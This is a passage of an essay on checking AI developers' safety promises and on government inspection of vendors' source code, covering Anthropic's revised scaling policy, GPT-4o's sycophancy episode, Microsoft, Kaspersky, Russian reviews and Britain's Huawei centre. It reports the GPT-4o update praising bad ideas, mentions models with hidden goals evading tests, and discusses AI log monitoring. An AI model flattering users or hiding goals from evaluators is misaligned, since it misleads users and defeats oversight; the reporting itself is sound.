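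Anthropic (2026) explained the change the day it was made. It had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too, but the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strictest safeguards might also be beyond any single company. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

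Anthropic's main argument in the new policy is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. One executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

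Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain another of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy. Under the old version, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. They also note that Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting. In 2012, Karnofsky had accepted that the Singularity Institute's motives were good but worried about its mistakes.

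In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers one of the very capable models described above and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but complain that the company is still "grading its own homework".

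In October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had reached one goal before the January 2027 deadline. It had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays for such discoveries. Anthropic itself set the goal, made the comparison and declared the result. Its account may be accurate, and the goal was at least specific enough that the company could have missed it. Anthropic (2026) also gave up a little control in April, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to help hold it to its mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

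### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change to its policy before it had to act on it. But he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He quotes an old argument in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing what the conditions were and never said they couldn't change.

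The old text partly supports this defence. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the second version, from 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. thezvi objects that this read like an exception for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to reach the thresholds first.

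Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. They still prefer an open retreat to a promise the company wasn't going to keep. Habryka, whose position is perhaps the most sensible, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for making the promise.

Anthropic published both versions and a list of the differences, so outsiders could discover this change without source code or leaked emails. Internal records would help establish whether its leaders already expected to drop the pledge while employees were citing it to critics.

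### Sincere now, binding later

An inspector who had visited Anthropic in late 2023, read all its code and questioned all its staff about the pledge might easily have concluded that the staff meant it. Hubinger's irritation with a doubter reads more like conviction than deceit. Even if the inspector had been right, the pledge would still have lasted less than two and a half years.

An outsider needs to know whether a developer means its promise today and whether the promise will survive when keeping it becomes expensive. In a hypothetical case, an outsider is 80 per cent confident that a developer is sincere. The outsider thinks a sincere developer has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its promise through five years of competition, and an insincere one has no chance. The promise then has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. An inspection that confirmed that the developer was sincere would raise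 this only to 50 per cent. The rest depends on what rivals, investors, governments and whoever runs the company by then will do, which an inspector cannot learn from the code.

A promise binds a developer to the extent that breaking it has consequences the developer cannot cancel. Anthropic's policy is weak in this respect because the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promise by suing for breach of charitable trust, but the claim failed because he filed it too late. California and New York have made a modest start by requiring the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These laws make it harder for a developer to stop having a policy, but do not by themselves guarantee that the policy will include a pause.

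A developer can also behave well without having promised to. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive described steps the company was taking voluntarily (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It had postponed starting to train its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

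In his post about the dropped pledge, thezvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time and the pause significantly hurt the company. Whether six weeks counts is debatable. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

A less generous reading of the delay is that it might reassure investors, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that month that the company had also activated part of its scaling policy, which might reassure investors too.

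Amodei had faced this kind of suspicion a few weeks earlier, in an exchange described in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, had listed conduct that made him doubt it, including the dropped pledge. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including delaying a model called Mythos and clashing with the US Department of War, and he acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Critics can indeed do that, so such lists rarely end the argument, but these decisions still count for more than statements that required no sacrifice.

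### Comparing a model with its published instructions

Some developers also publish what they want their models to do, which outsiders can compare with what the models do. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should respond to users and whose instructions should take priority. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. xAI publishes system prompts for its Grok models, the standing instructions it places before a user's conversation. It began publishing them in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt.

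When a company publishes its model's prompt, outsiders can look for instructions in it, such as one to favour the owner's opinions, or question the model to see whether it follows the prompt. But they usually can't confirm that the company is running the prompt it published. The prompt also doesn't show the effects of training, which shapes much of the model's behaviour.

The Model Spec and the constitution cover more of what the developer wants but are less useful for explaining a failure. If a model flatters people when its developer has said it shouldn't, the developer may have tried and failed to prevent this, or may have rewarded the flattery because customers liked it. Outsiders also can't question models that only the company's employees use. A model with a hidden goal might follow the published rules in every conversation outsiders try, so finding the goal would take different tests.

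In its Model Spec, OpenAI had told its models not to be sycophantic. But in April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT, and users soon posted conversations in which the model lavished praise on bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said it thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good.

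Users found this mismatch without seeing any code, using only the published rule and the model. They might have found it sooner if OpenAI had released the weights before the update. Someone who read the training code might have noticed the new signal, but its effect would have been hard to predict from the code alone. OpenAI's internal records contained the testers' doubts and the decision to go ahead despite them. These facts are the most relevant to how seriously the company took its own rule, and the public knows them because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

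Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic aims to log all critical work on its models in one place and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the constitution. The logs could show whether a model departs from its published values by accident or because somebody trained it to. Because the logs will belong to Anthropic, outsiders will depend on the company's account of them unless the evaluators it pledged in 2026 to admit can read the logs directly.

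## Governments reading software vendors' source code

Governments that ran Windows in the 1990s similarly had to take Microsoft's word that it contained no backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone access or control without the user's knowledge. They had the binary but not the source code, so they couldn't easily check. In the early 2000s Microsoft began to let some governments read the code. Other vendors have since done the same, several because a government would not otherwise let them sell.

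### Microsoft's Government Security Program

Microsoft announced its Government Security Program on 14 January 2003. NATO and Atlas, a Russian organisation acting with the authority of the state's communications security agency, had already signed agreements. In the announcement, Microsoft (2003) said that governments had asked for a way to assess the security of the products they used. The director of Atlas added that Russian authorities had been less willing to use Microsoft's products partly because they could not get the source code.

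Competition was probably another reason, although Microsoft did not mention it. Governments could already use Linux, a free open source operating system. Microsoft made Linux less appealing to governments that feared American spying by letting their officials read the Windows source code for free.

Governments got much narrower access than an open source licence gives. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code*, officials could read the code of Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003 with a licensed review tool, but they could not alter, compile or disclose it. About 60 countries qualified, and they didn't have to be Windows users. Microsoft considered each country's record on intellectual property. It excluded countries under US trade embargoes, which then included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, though their governments probably had more reason than most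 to worry about an American backdoor.

Each government that takes part decides whether to disclose it. In 2003 Microsoft would not say whether it was talking to the US government. Citizens who would trust their own government's verdict on Windows may therefore have no way to know whether it has reached one.

Officials can now search and view the code on a read-only website, and Microsoft usually expects them to do so before they visit one of its Transparency Centers, secure sites for closer inspection. Its chief lawyer, Brad Smith, set out the plan for the centres in 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. He wanted them to help government customers "review our source code" (Fortune, 2016). The first opened at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond in 2014, the second in Brussels in 2015, and two more in Singapore and Brasília in October 2016 (Microsoft,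 2016). Another had opened in Beijing that September.

The programme has grown slowly, with more agencies joining from participating governments but few new governments. Microsoft's *New Beijing Transparency Center announced* reported almost 70 agencies from almost 40 governments and international organisations. The company's current page, *Government Security Program*, reports more than 100 agencies from over 40.

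The number of Microsoft's centres has fallen from five to four, and the missing one is almost certainly Beijing. *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reports that Microsoft confirmed for the first time that it had shut its centres in China. A representative said they had "long been retired" and that nobody had visited one since 2019. That suggests disuse, though Microsoft had other reasons to be careful, because it was also restricting Chinese firms' early access to news of security flaws. Its page about the centres still listed China the following month.

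### What reading establishes without compiling

Suppose an official reading the Windows source code finds a secret password that unlocks any Windows computer. She can quickly check whether it works by trying it on an installed copy. Even if she can't try it, the finding is strong evidence of a backdoor, since a vendor has no obvious reason to plant a fake one in the code it shows to customers.

If a government inspector reads all the source code and finds no backdoor, she can conclude only that the code she was shown contains none that she could recognise. To conclude that her ministry's computers have no backdoor, she would also have to know four things.

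1. Microsoft showed her all the code that goes into the product.
2. It built the installed binary from that code and not from a slightly different version.
3. The tools that turned the code into a binary added nothing.
4. No later update has changed the result.

Reading the code alone shows none of these. If she compiled it herself and got exactly the binary her ministry installed, she could be fairly confident of the first two for that version. She would still have to trust the tools and repeat the exercise after every update. British inspectors of the Chinese company Huawei spent years trying to establish this kind of match, called binary equivalence.

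Microsoft's centres now offer some of what the 2003 terms ruled out. Visitors can compile components and compare individual binaries with those Microsoft ships, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*. They can also use a disassembler and decompiler, which help an expert work back from a binary towards readable code, and bring their own tools if Microsoft approves them. If a component matches, an inspector can apply what she learned from the source to the product, although compiling components is still much less than building all of Windows.

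Visits last from one day to two weeks, and a centre has eight workstations. Windows has perhaps 50 million lines of code. Eight people each reading 200 lines an hour for ten eight-hour days would get through 128,000 lines, or about a quarter of one per cent, so it makes sense for visitors to choose what to read. Microsoft's suggestions include the random number generators, which are a good choice because anyone who can predict the numbers can often break the encryption that uses them.

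Even when inspectors find a flaw, they may not learn much about the vendor's intentions. For example, an attacker may be able to take over a program that fails to check the length of some input. The missing check looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose.

### China's access to Windows

China joined the programme in February 2003 and probably tested it harder than any other member. That year a Chinese evaluation body called CNITSEC opened a laboratory for reading Windows source code, and a 2007 agreement extended its access to Office, according to *Microsoft in China*, a report by the consultancy Horizon Advisory that is highly critical of Microsoft. Yet China later barred Windows 8 from new government computers, according to ITPro's *Windows 8 banned by Chinese government*. The notice announcing the ban concerned energy saving as well as security and did not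 explain the connection.

Microsoft then let a Chinese partner help make the product, through a joint venture with a state-owned defence conglomerate. Horizon Advisory found that Microsoft held only 49 per cent of the venture. The venture produced a government edition of Windows 10 with security features developed in China and some usual functions switched off. Fortune (2017) reported that China's customs service and the city of Shanghai were among its first customers.

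The special edition did not sell as well as Microsoft had hoped. In 2017 China also introduced purchasing guidelines for "safe and reliable" technology, and Microsoft told Reuters that the government had never regarded any foreign operating system as meeting them. Business Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, which carries the Reuters story, adds that five of six official purchasing guides did not recommend Microsoft. The sixth included the special edition, subject to unexplained extra requirements.

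In 2026 China began removing even that edition from state bodies, according to The Next Web's *China is removing Microsoft’s Windows 10 from state agencies*. The joint venture had planned to retire it in February 2027, but the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, told some organisations to uninstall it early. TechSpot attributes the early removal to data-security concerns that officials did not specify.

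The Chinese government could read the Windows source code and have the product altered to its own specification, and it still wanted to replace it. This doesn't show that the inspections found problems or were done badly. China has promoted domestic software since 2017, and a government that wants its own industry to replace Windows will do so whatever its inspectors report. The Chinese government may also have had a security concern that no inspection could remove, because Microsoft is subject to American law and customers depend on it for updates.

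### Kaspersky's offer of inspection

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky invited inspection after the US government had stopped trusting it. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the company's products. The department cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the state demand a company's help and intercept data crossing Russian networks. Antivirus software can also read almost everything on a computer, so whoever controls the company could learn a great deal. Congress soon passed a law banning federal use of the products.

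Kaspersky announced a Global Transparency Initiative that October and opened its first transparency centre in Zurich the next year. It invited reviewers to examine its source code, its updates and its rules for detecting malicious software. Reviewers could also build the software from the source and compare it with the version customers receive, which officials reading Windows in 2003 could not do. Kaspersky also moved the processing of many customers' data from Russia to Switzerland. These steps were expensive, and by the reasoning about costly signals they should have made the company somewhat more believable, since a company that had hidden a backdoor would risk its discovery.

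In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and cybersecurity products to American customers. New sales had to end that July and updates in September. The department's published argument was that Russia could direct the company, the software had privileged access to customers' machines, and Kaspersky could use an update to install something harmful or could withhold an update that customers needed. This argument did not depend on finding a backdoor. The department concluded that only a ban would remove the risk.

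Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns rather than a thorough evaluation of its products. It said it had proposed a system for a trusted third party to verify its products.

Both sides may have been accurate, since Kaspersky offered evidence about what its software did, while the Commerce Department worried about what the company might have to do later. Antivirus software receives updates constantly, so a reviewer would have to approve each one before customers installed it, and quickly enough to keep them protected against new attacks. A clean review of last month's code would not answer the department's argument, which leaves even an honest company with no way to clear itself. Foreign governments could make much the same argument against American vendors.

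### Russia's condition of sale

Russia requires foreign vendors of security products to have their source code inspected. The Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) run the process. The FSB is an intelligence agency that also approves the sale of sophisticated technology in Russia. FSTEC is a defence agency that counters cyber-espionage and certifies products for the public sector. The vendor hires a laboratory accredited by the Russian government, and the laboratory's staff read the code, often in a secure "clean room". If the vendor refuses, the authorities can delay approval indefinitely or deny it.

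Reuters brought the process to wide attention with an investigation that Fortune published as *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017). FSTEC's records showed that it had reviewed source code for 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013 (fewer than one a year) and for 28 in the three years before the investigation (more than nine a year). Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee had agreed to reviews.

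Russia said it wanted to review source code to make sure that foreign spy agencies had not hidden backdoors in the products. It had some reason to worry after Snowden's leaks. The US government also audits source code for some defence contracts. But Russia's demands for reviews grew fastest after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and relations with Washington collapsed. Six current and former US officials told Reuters that they suspected Russia was looking for weaknesses to exploit. US officials had warned companies of the danger, but in most cases they had no legal power to stop the reviews.

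### The review of ArcSight

The most alarming of these reviews concerned ArcSight, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) product that detects possible intrusions into computer networks. It collects records of activity from servers and firewalls, up to hundreds of thousands a second, and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns such as a burst of failed logins. Much of the US military used it, including on the network that carries classified information.

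In 2016 Echelon, a Moscow laboratory, reviewed ArcSight's source code for FSTEC so that HPE could sell the product to Russia's public sector. Reuters reported the review in October 2017, in a story iTnews ran as *HPE allowed Russia to review ArcSight source code*. Former intelligence officials, former ArcSight employees and independent experts said the review could help Russia find flaws that would blind the Pentagon to an attack. HPE called Reuters' questions about such flaws hypothetical and speculative. Alan Paller, founder of a training institute for security analysts, pointed out that an intruder would first have to get past several other defences.

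HPE said the Russian testers worked at one of its research centres outside Russia, under its close supervision, and that no code left the premises. McAfee also held its reviews on its own premises, in the United States, and SAP held them in a secure facility in Germany. Cisco let regulators see only small parts of its code and checked those parts beforehand for weaknesses that hackers could use.

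These precautions make it hard to steal the program, which matters to a vendor worried about competitors, but they do much less to stop a tester from noticing a mistake and remembering where it is. Cisco's precaution deals with that problem better, but an inspector learns less about the product as a whole when the vendor chooses and cleans the code beforehand.

HPE told Reuters that the review had found no backdoor vulnerabilities. It would not say whether it had told the Pentagon about the review, but the Pentagon's network agency said HPE had not. The contracts did not require HPE to disclose the review. The Russian state had arranged a source code review of ArcSight, but the agency had not asked for one before buying the software, and did not generally ask for one with off-the-shelf products.

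Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, defended the reviews, telling Reuters that "if a vulnerability is found, everyone is happy" because the testers prove their skill and the developer can improve the product. He said he had to report flaws to the Russian government but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC likewise said laboratories tell foreign developers before adding a flaw to its database.

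If the laboratories report the flaws they find to the developer, the reviews do some good, and not only for Russia. The benefit could be considerable, since Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company found vulnerabilities in half of the Russian and foreign software it reviewed. But until the developer writes a repair and its customers install it, the Russian state may know of a flaw that the Pentagon doesn't. It is also hard to see how an outsider could confirm that a laboratory reports every flaw it finds. Echelon was an official testing laboratory for the FSB, and the Defence Ministry had given it medals for the protection of state secrets, though Markov called the medals generic and insignificant.

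None of the people Reuters interviewed could point to a hack or an act of espionage that a review had made possible. Russia had been reviewing Western products for about twenty years, so this is some evidence against the worst fears. It is weaker than it sounds, because hackers find plenty of flaws without source code, and investigators can rarely tell from an attack how the hacker found the flaw.

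### Vendors that refused

Symantec, another American security company, had cooperated with Russian reviews, but in early 2016 it decided to refuse every review that a government required for entering a market. It told Reuters that one of the laboratories was not independent enough of the Russian government, although it didn't believe Russia had tried to hack its products. Because of its refusal, it could no longer get approval to sell some of its business products in Russia, and a spokeswoman said it did "minimal business there".

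McAfee stopped allowing foreign governments to review its source code in 2017, after it separated from Intel, and said it had no evidence that the reviews had caused a security problem. The British company Micro Focus, which had bought ArcSight, instead restricted reviews by "high-risk" governments, requiring its chief executive's approval for them. Fortune's *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017) reports both decisions, and also that US Senator Jeanne Shaheen had asked the Pentagon how it managed the risks of software that foreign governments had inspected.

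Symantec's refusal is a good example of a costly signal. It gave up sales to show its other customers that it would not expose its products, and a company that cared little about those customers would have found that harder to justify. But Symantec was trying to earn trust by keeping its code closed, which is the opposite of what advocates of openness expect.

From 2014 to 2016 Apple turned down Chinese requests for its source code, and American investigators have also failed to get it. Apple kept selling iPhones in China, so a vendor whose products a country badly wants apparently has less to lose by refusing than a security company that depends on official certificates.

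### India's proposals for smartphones

The Apple episode came up again in January 2026, when Reuters reported on Indian plans for phone security. Dawn's *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt* (2026) carries the story, which drew on confidential documents and four people familiar with the discussions. India had drafted 83 standards in 2023 and was now considering making them legally binding. Manufacturers would assess the security of their own phones, and Indian laboratories could then check their claims by reviewing and analysing the source code. Companies would also have to notify a government centre before releasing major updates, which the centre could test.

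That last requirement would address the weakness of a one-time review, because officials could examine each important change. It would also delay urgent fixes. The manufacturers' association, MAIT, called advance approval of updates impractical for that reason. It said that source code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy concerns, and that the EU, North America and Australia had no such requirements.

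The government denied the story the same day. Its fact-checking unit labelled it fake and said India had not proposed forcing manufacturers to share source code, according to NDTV Profit's *No Proposal To Force Smartphone Makers To Share Source Code, Govt Clarifies* (2026). Bhushan's *India's Digital Shield* reports that the IT ministry accused Reuters of ignoring comments from the industry association to sensationalise the news. The government described its talks with companies as routine consultation and said it had made no final rules.

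The two accounts conflict less than the word "fake" implies. A government can discuss a draft that contains a source code requirement without formally proposing it. Before the denial, the ministry's senior official had told Reuters that he would consider legitimate concerns with an open mind and that it was "premature to read more into it". His remarks suggest that a draft existed but was still unsettled.

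### Rules against demanding source code

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, thought that reviewers stealing ideas was a bigger danger than their finding flaws. In Fortune's *White House Official Warns U.S. Tech Companies Against Doing This* (2017), he called forced reviews protectionist and wondered whether Chinese competitors would start to copy features from products whose source code Chinese officials had read. Several trade agreements also treat demands for source code as barriers to trade.

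The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, took effect in 2018 among countries including Japan, Canada and Australia. Article 14.17 bars members from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person or company from another member. The rule covers only mass-market software and products that contain it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Companies can still agree to disclose source code in a commercial contract, and a government can still require them to change their code to comply with its laws.

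The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, goes further. Article 19.16 protects algorithms expressed in source code as well as the code itself, and it has no exception for critical infrastructure. It lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator could use this exception to investigate a suspected fault in one product, but would have more trouble using it to justify reading every product's code before sale.

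Neither agreement would have prevented the ArcSight review. Russia, like China and India, belongs to neither. The digital trade chapters of both also exclude government procurement, so a member could still insist on reading code before buying software for its own ministries.

The United States had wanted a similar rule at the World Trade Organization, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for the proposals on source code and the free flow of data. The US Trade Representative's office said that many countries were reconsidering their policies and that trade rules should leave room for the debate. Supporters of the withdrawal feared that a ban on demanding source code would also stop governments from examining algorithms for discrimination and other harms, a concern that now extends to AI developers. Critics thought the withdrawal would make it easier for China and others to demand American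 companies' secrets. The text negotiators published in July 2024 contains no source code rule.

Congress had meanwhile dealt with the Pentagon's ignorance of the ArcSight review. Section 1655 of the defence act for 2019 bars the department from using many kinds of information technology unless the supplier discloses certain foreign reviews of its code. Suppliers must disclose reviews by any foreign government if the product was developed specially for the department, but for commercial products they need only disclose reviews by governments on a list of those that pose a cybersecurity risk. The law lets the department learn who else has read the code and demand measures to reduce the risk, but it does not forbid the reviews. The department proposed the detailed rule for contractors in November 2024, more than six years after the act passed.

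### Inspectors with interests of their own

FSTEC could trust Echelon's report because it had accredited the laboratory and could punish it for careless work. An American customer who heard from HPE that the Russians had found no backdoor had much less reason to trust the result. If Echelon had found a useful flaw and secretly passed it to Russian intelligence, its public report would have looked the same.

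Horizon Advisory makes a similar accusation against CNITSEC, the body that read Microsoft's code for China. Other researchers had already connected CNITSEC to the Ministry of State Security, and the official who signed the 2003 agreement was reportedly a senior figure in the ministry's technical espionage bureau. Adam Kozy, a former FBI analyst, investigated the connection for the security company CrowdStrike and testified about it to a US commission in 2022. He said CNITSEC picked valuable flaws out of Microsoft's source code, and that it held back reports of some flaws so that hackers working for the ministry could use them first.

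His main example is a flaw in Microsoft Office that a contractor for the ministry exploited about a month before a Chinese security company disclosed it in 2018. The timing fits the accusation, but the hackers could also have found the flaw without source code. The flaw was in Equation Editor, an old component of Office. In November 2017 the security company 0patch found signs that Microsoft had fixed a different flaw in that component by editing the binary by hand, which a company would rarely do if it had usable source code. If Microsoft couldn't work from the source code, CNITSEC is unlikely to have found the flaw the contractor exploited by reading that code.

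The general worry is still reasonable despite the weak example, because even an honest inspector may have to hand over what it learns to its government. China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government since 2021, and Markov described a similar duty in Russia. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg that the Chinese firms that received early notice of flaws from Microsoft "have to respond to incentives from the government" (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2025).

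An inspector both sides trusted would solve much of this, but the vendors' experience suggests such inspectors are hard to find. Symantec would not admit laboratories that had ties to a foreign state or earned most of their income from government-required tests. Russia would accept only laboratories it had accredited itself. Symantec refused to let Echelon in because of its closeness to the Russian state, which was an advantage in Moscow.

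## Britain's inspection of Huawei's source code

Britain partly solved the shortage of inspectors whom both sides trust. The Chinese company Huawei owned the inspection centre and employed the inspectors, but the British state decided who could work there. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement meant to reduce the risks of using Huawei equipment in national telecoms networks. From 2015, a supervising board published a yearly report on its work. Lawyers at Skadden (2019) called the 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about flaws in Huawei's products by any government to date.

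### A centre owned by the company it inspected

The centre's permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. New recruits typically waited six months for it and worked under escort in the meantime. In 2018 one recruit failed the vetting and had to leave.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that the centre was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters. It wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, or at least stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing them, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei continued to employ the staff, but in early 2014 the government set up the Oversight Board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later chaired it. A senior Huawei executive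 was deputy chair, and the other members included two Huawei UK managers, civil servants and representatives of BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

All members of the HCSEC Oversight Board, including Huawei's, agreed to its *Annual Report 2019* and the two that followed. Huawei's executives may have felt they had little choice, since the company wanted to keep selling in Britain. Even so, their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the findings as a British invention.

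The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. It checked whether the rest of Huawei could improperly influence the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of work or reports, and found no major concerns. The lapses it found were small, but they show where Huawei still had some control. In 2019 Huawei delivered five of 30 pieces of hardware and three of 27 sets of software late. Huawei also received three reports on low-impact flaws before the NCSC or the operators saw them. The centre's director had authority over its finances and staffing only through a letter from Huawei, which expired in December 2020 before Huawei had issued the next one. The auditors were not asked to judge the inspectors' technical skill, which the NCSC reviewed itself, or whether a vendor should own its inspectors.

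The NCSC, the operators and the centre chose the products together, and an NCSC technical director approved the final programme. The aim was to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. The HCSEC Oversight Board complained in its *Annual Report 2021* that "a contractual matter" had in practice limited the NCSC's choice during 2020. The board linked the matter to uncertainty about a new telecoms security law but did not explain it further.

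When the inspectors found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could keep the full details from Huawei until Britain had protected itself, even though they were Huawei employees. Few customers can get such an arrangement from a vendor. The inspectors withheld details this way in 2019.

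The centre was small for the amount of equipment it had to inspect. In 2018 its 38 staff completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of operators' wider installations. In 2020 it had 39 staff but completed only 24 product evaluations, because the pandemic kept many of them out of the secure building. The inspectors used software tools to scan the code because there was too much to read in full.

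### What the inspectors found in the code

The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018. They also compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the radio equipment that connects phones to the network. Huawei intended the later version to include all its recent improvements.

One test concerned OpenSSL, a free library of code that many programs use to encrypt their communications. A well-managed product would normally contain one up-to-date copy. The earlier version of Huawei's software contained 70 complete copies of four different releases, and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The later version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some public since 2006.

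The inspectors also counted calls to unsafe functions. The programming language C has old functions that copy data without checking whether it fits the space set aside for it. If it doesn't fit, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can sometimes take control of the machine. Safer versions require the programmer to state how much space there is, and Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe ones. On one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11 per cent of the direct calls to functions that copy blocks of memory were to unsafe versions, as were 22 per cent of the direct calls to functions that copy text. The inspectors took these counts from the binary, so the unsafe functions were in the product.

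In some of Huawei's source code, programmers had given a function the name of a safe copy function, but it discarded the size limit and called the unsafe one. Someone checking the code for unsafe calls could easily miss it. The Oversight Board thought that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

Many products also ran on another company's old operating system, whose normal support was about to end. All programs on it shared one memory space, so a flaw in one could expose the rest. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter to update or replace.

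The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes critical flaws that the centre found in 2019 in Huawei's equipment for fixed networks, such as household broadband. Operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but its repair added a command that switched off other protective checks.

Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The Oversight Board called this a proposed budget for "as yet unspecified activities" and asked for a plan. The inspectors had much more success getting Huawei to fix the mistakes they found than getting it to stop making them. In 2020 Huawei repaired every vulnerability the centre reported, but the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of its products.

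### Matching the source code to the installed equipment

Inspecting the source code would have been of limited use if operators were running different software. Huawei sent source code to Banbury but built the official binaries in China. To establish binary equivalence, the inspectors had to build each product themselves and compare their binaries with Huawei's. They could accept explainable differences, such as the time of the build.

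The comparison works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code always produces the same binary. Otherwise, even a product that nobody has tampered with will fail, and an inspector who finds thousands of differences can't tell whether one of them is a backdoor.

The centre first tried to show equivalence in 2011, but failed for a more basic reason. According to the Oversight Board, Huawei's delivery team had been extracting and sending only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply the full code along with its build environments (the software and settings used to build a product). It appears to have supplied the full code since 2017, so the centre had apparently been inspecting incomplete code for about six years.

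The inspectors then found that Huawei's build process was disorderly. Its build machines still held source code from earlier builds. Some of its tools produced different results from the same source, or results that depended on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings.

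By the time of the 2018 report, one broadband product had a repeatable build, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on versions of other software that didn't suit their networks. The centre had not finished its work on three more trial products by the end of the year. Eight years after the centre opened, the Oversight Board said nobody could be confident that the source code it examined was exactly the code used to build the binaries in British networks.

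In 2019 the centre verified equivalence for eight product builds. This was progress because it gave the NCSC confidence that the centre had inspected those products. In the 2020 report, the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last, because Huawei was still producing each match as a special project for Britain rather than through its ordinary build process. Huawei also met the NCSC's expectations for eight builds in 2020, and it promised equivalence from that December for official releases of all the network products it sold to British operators.

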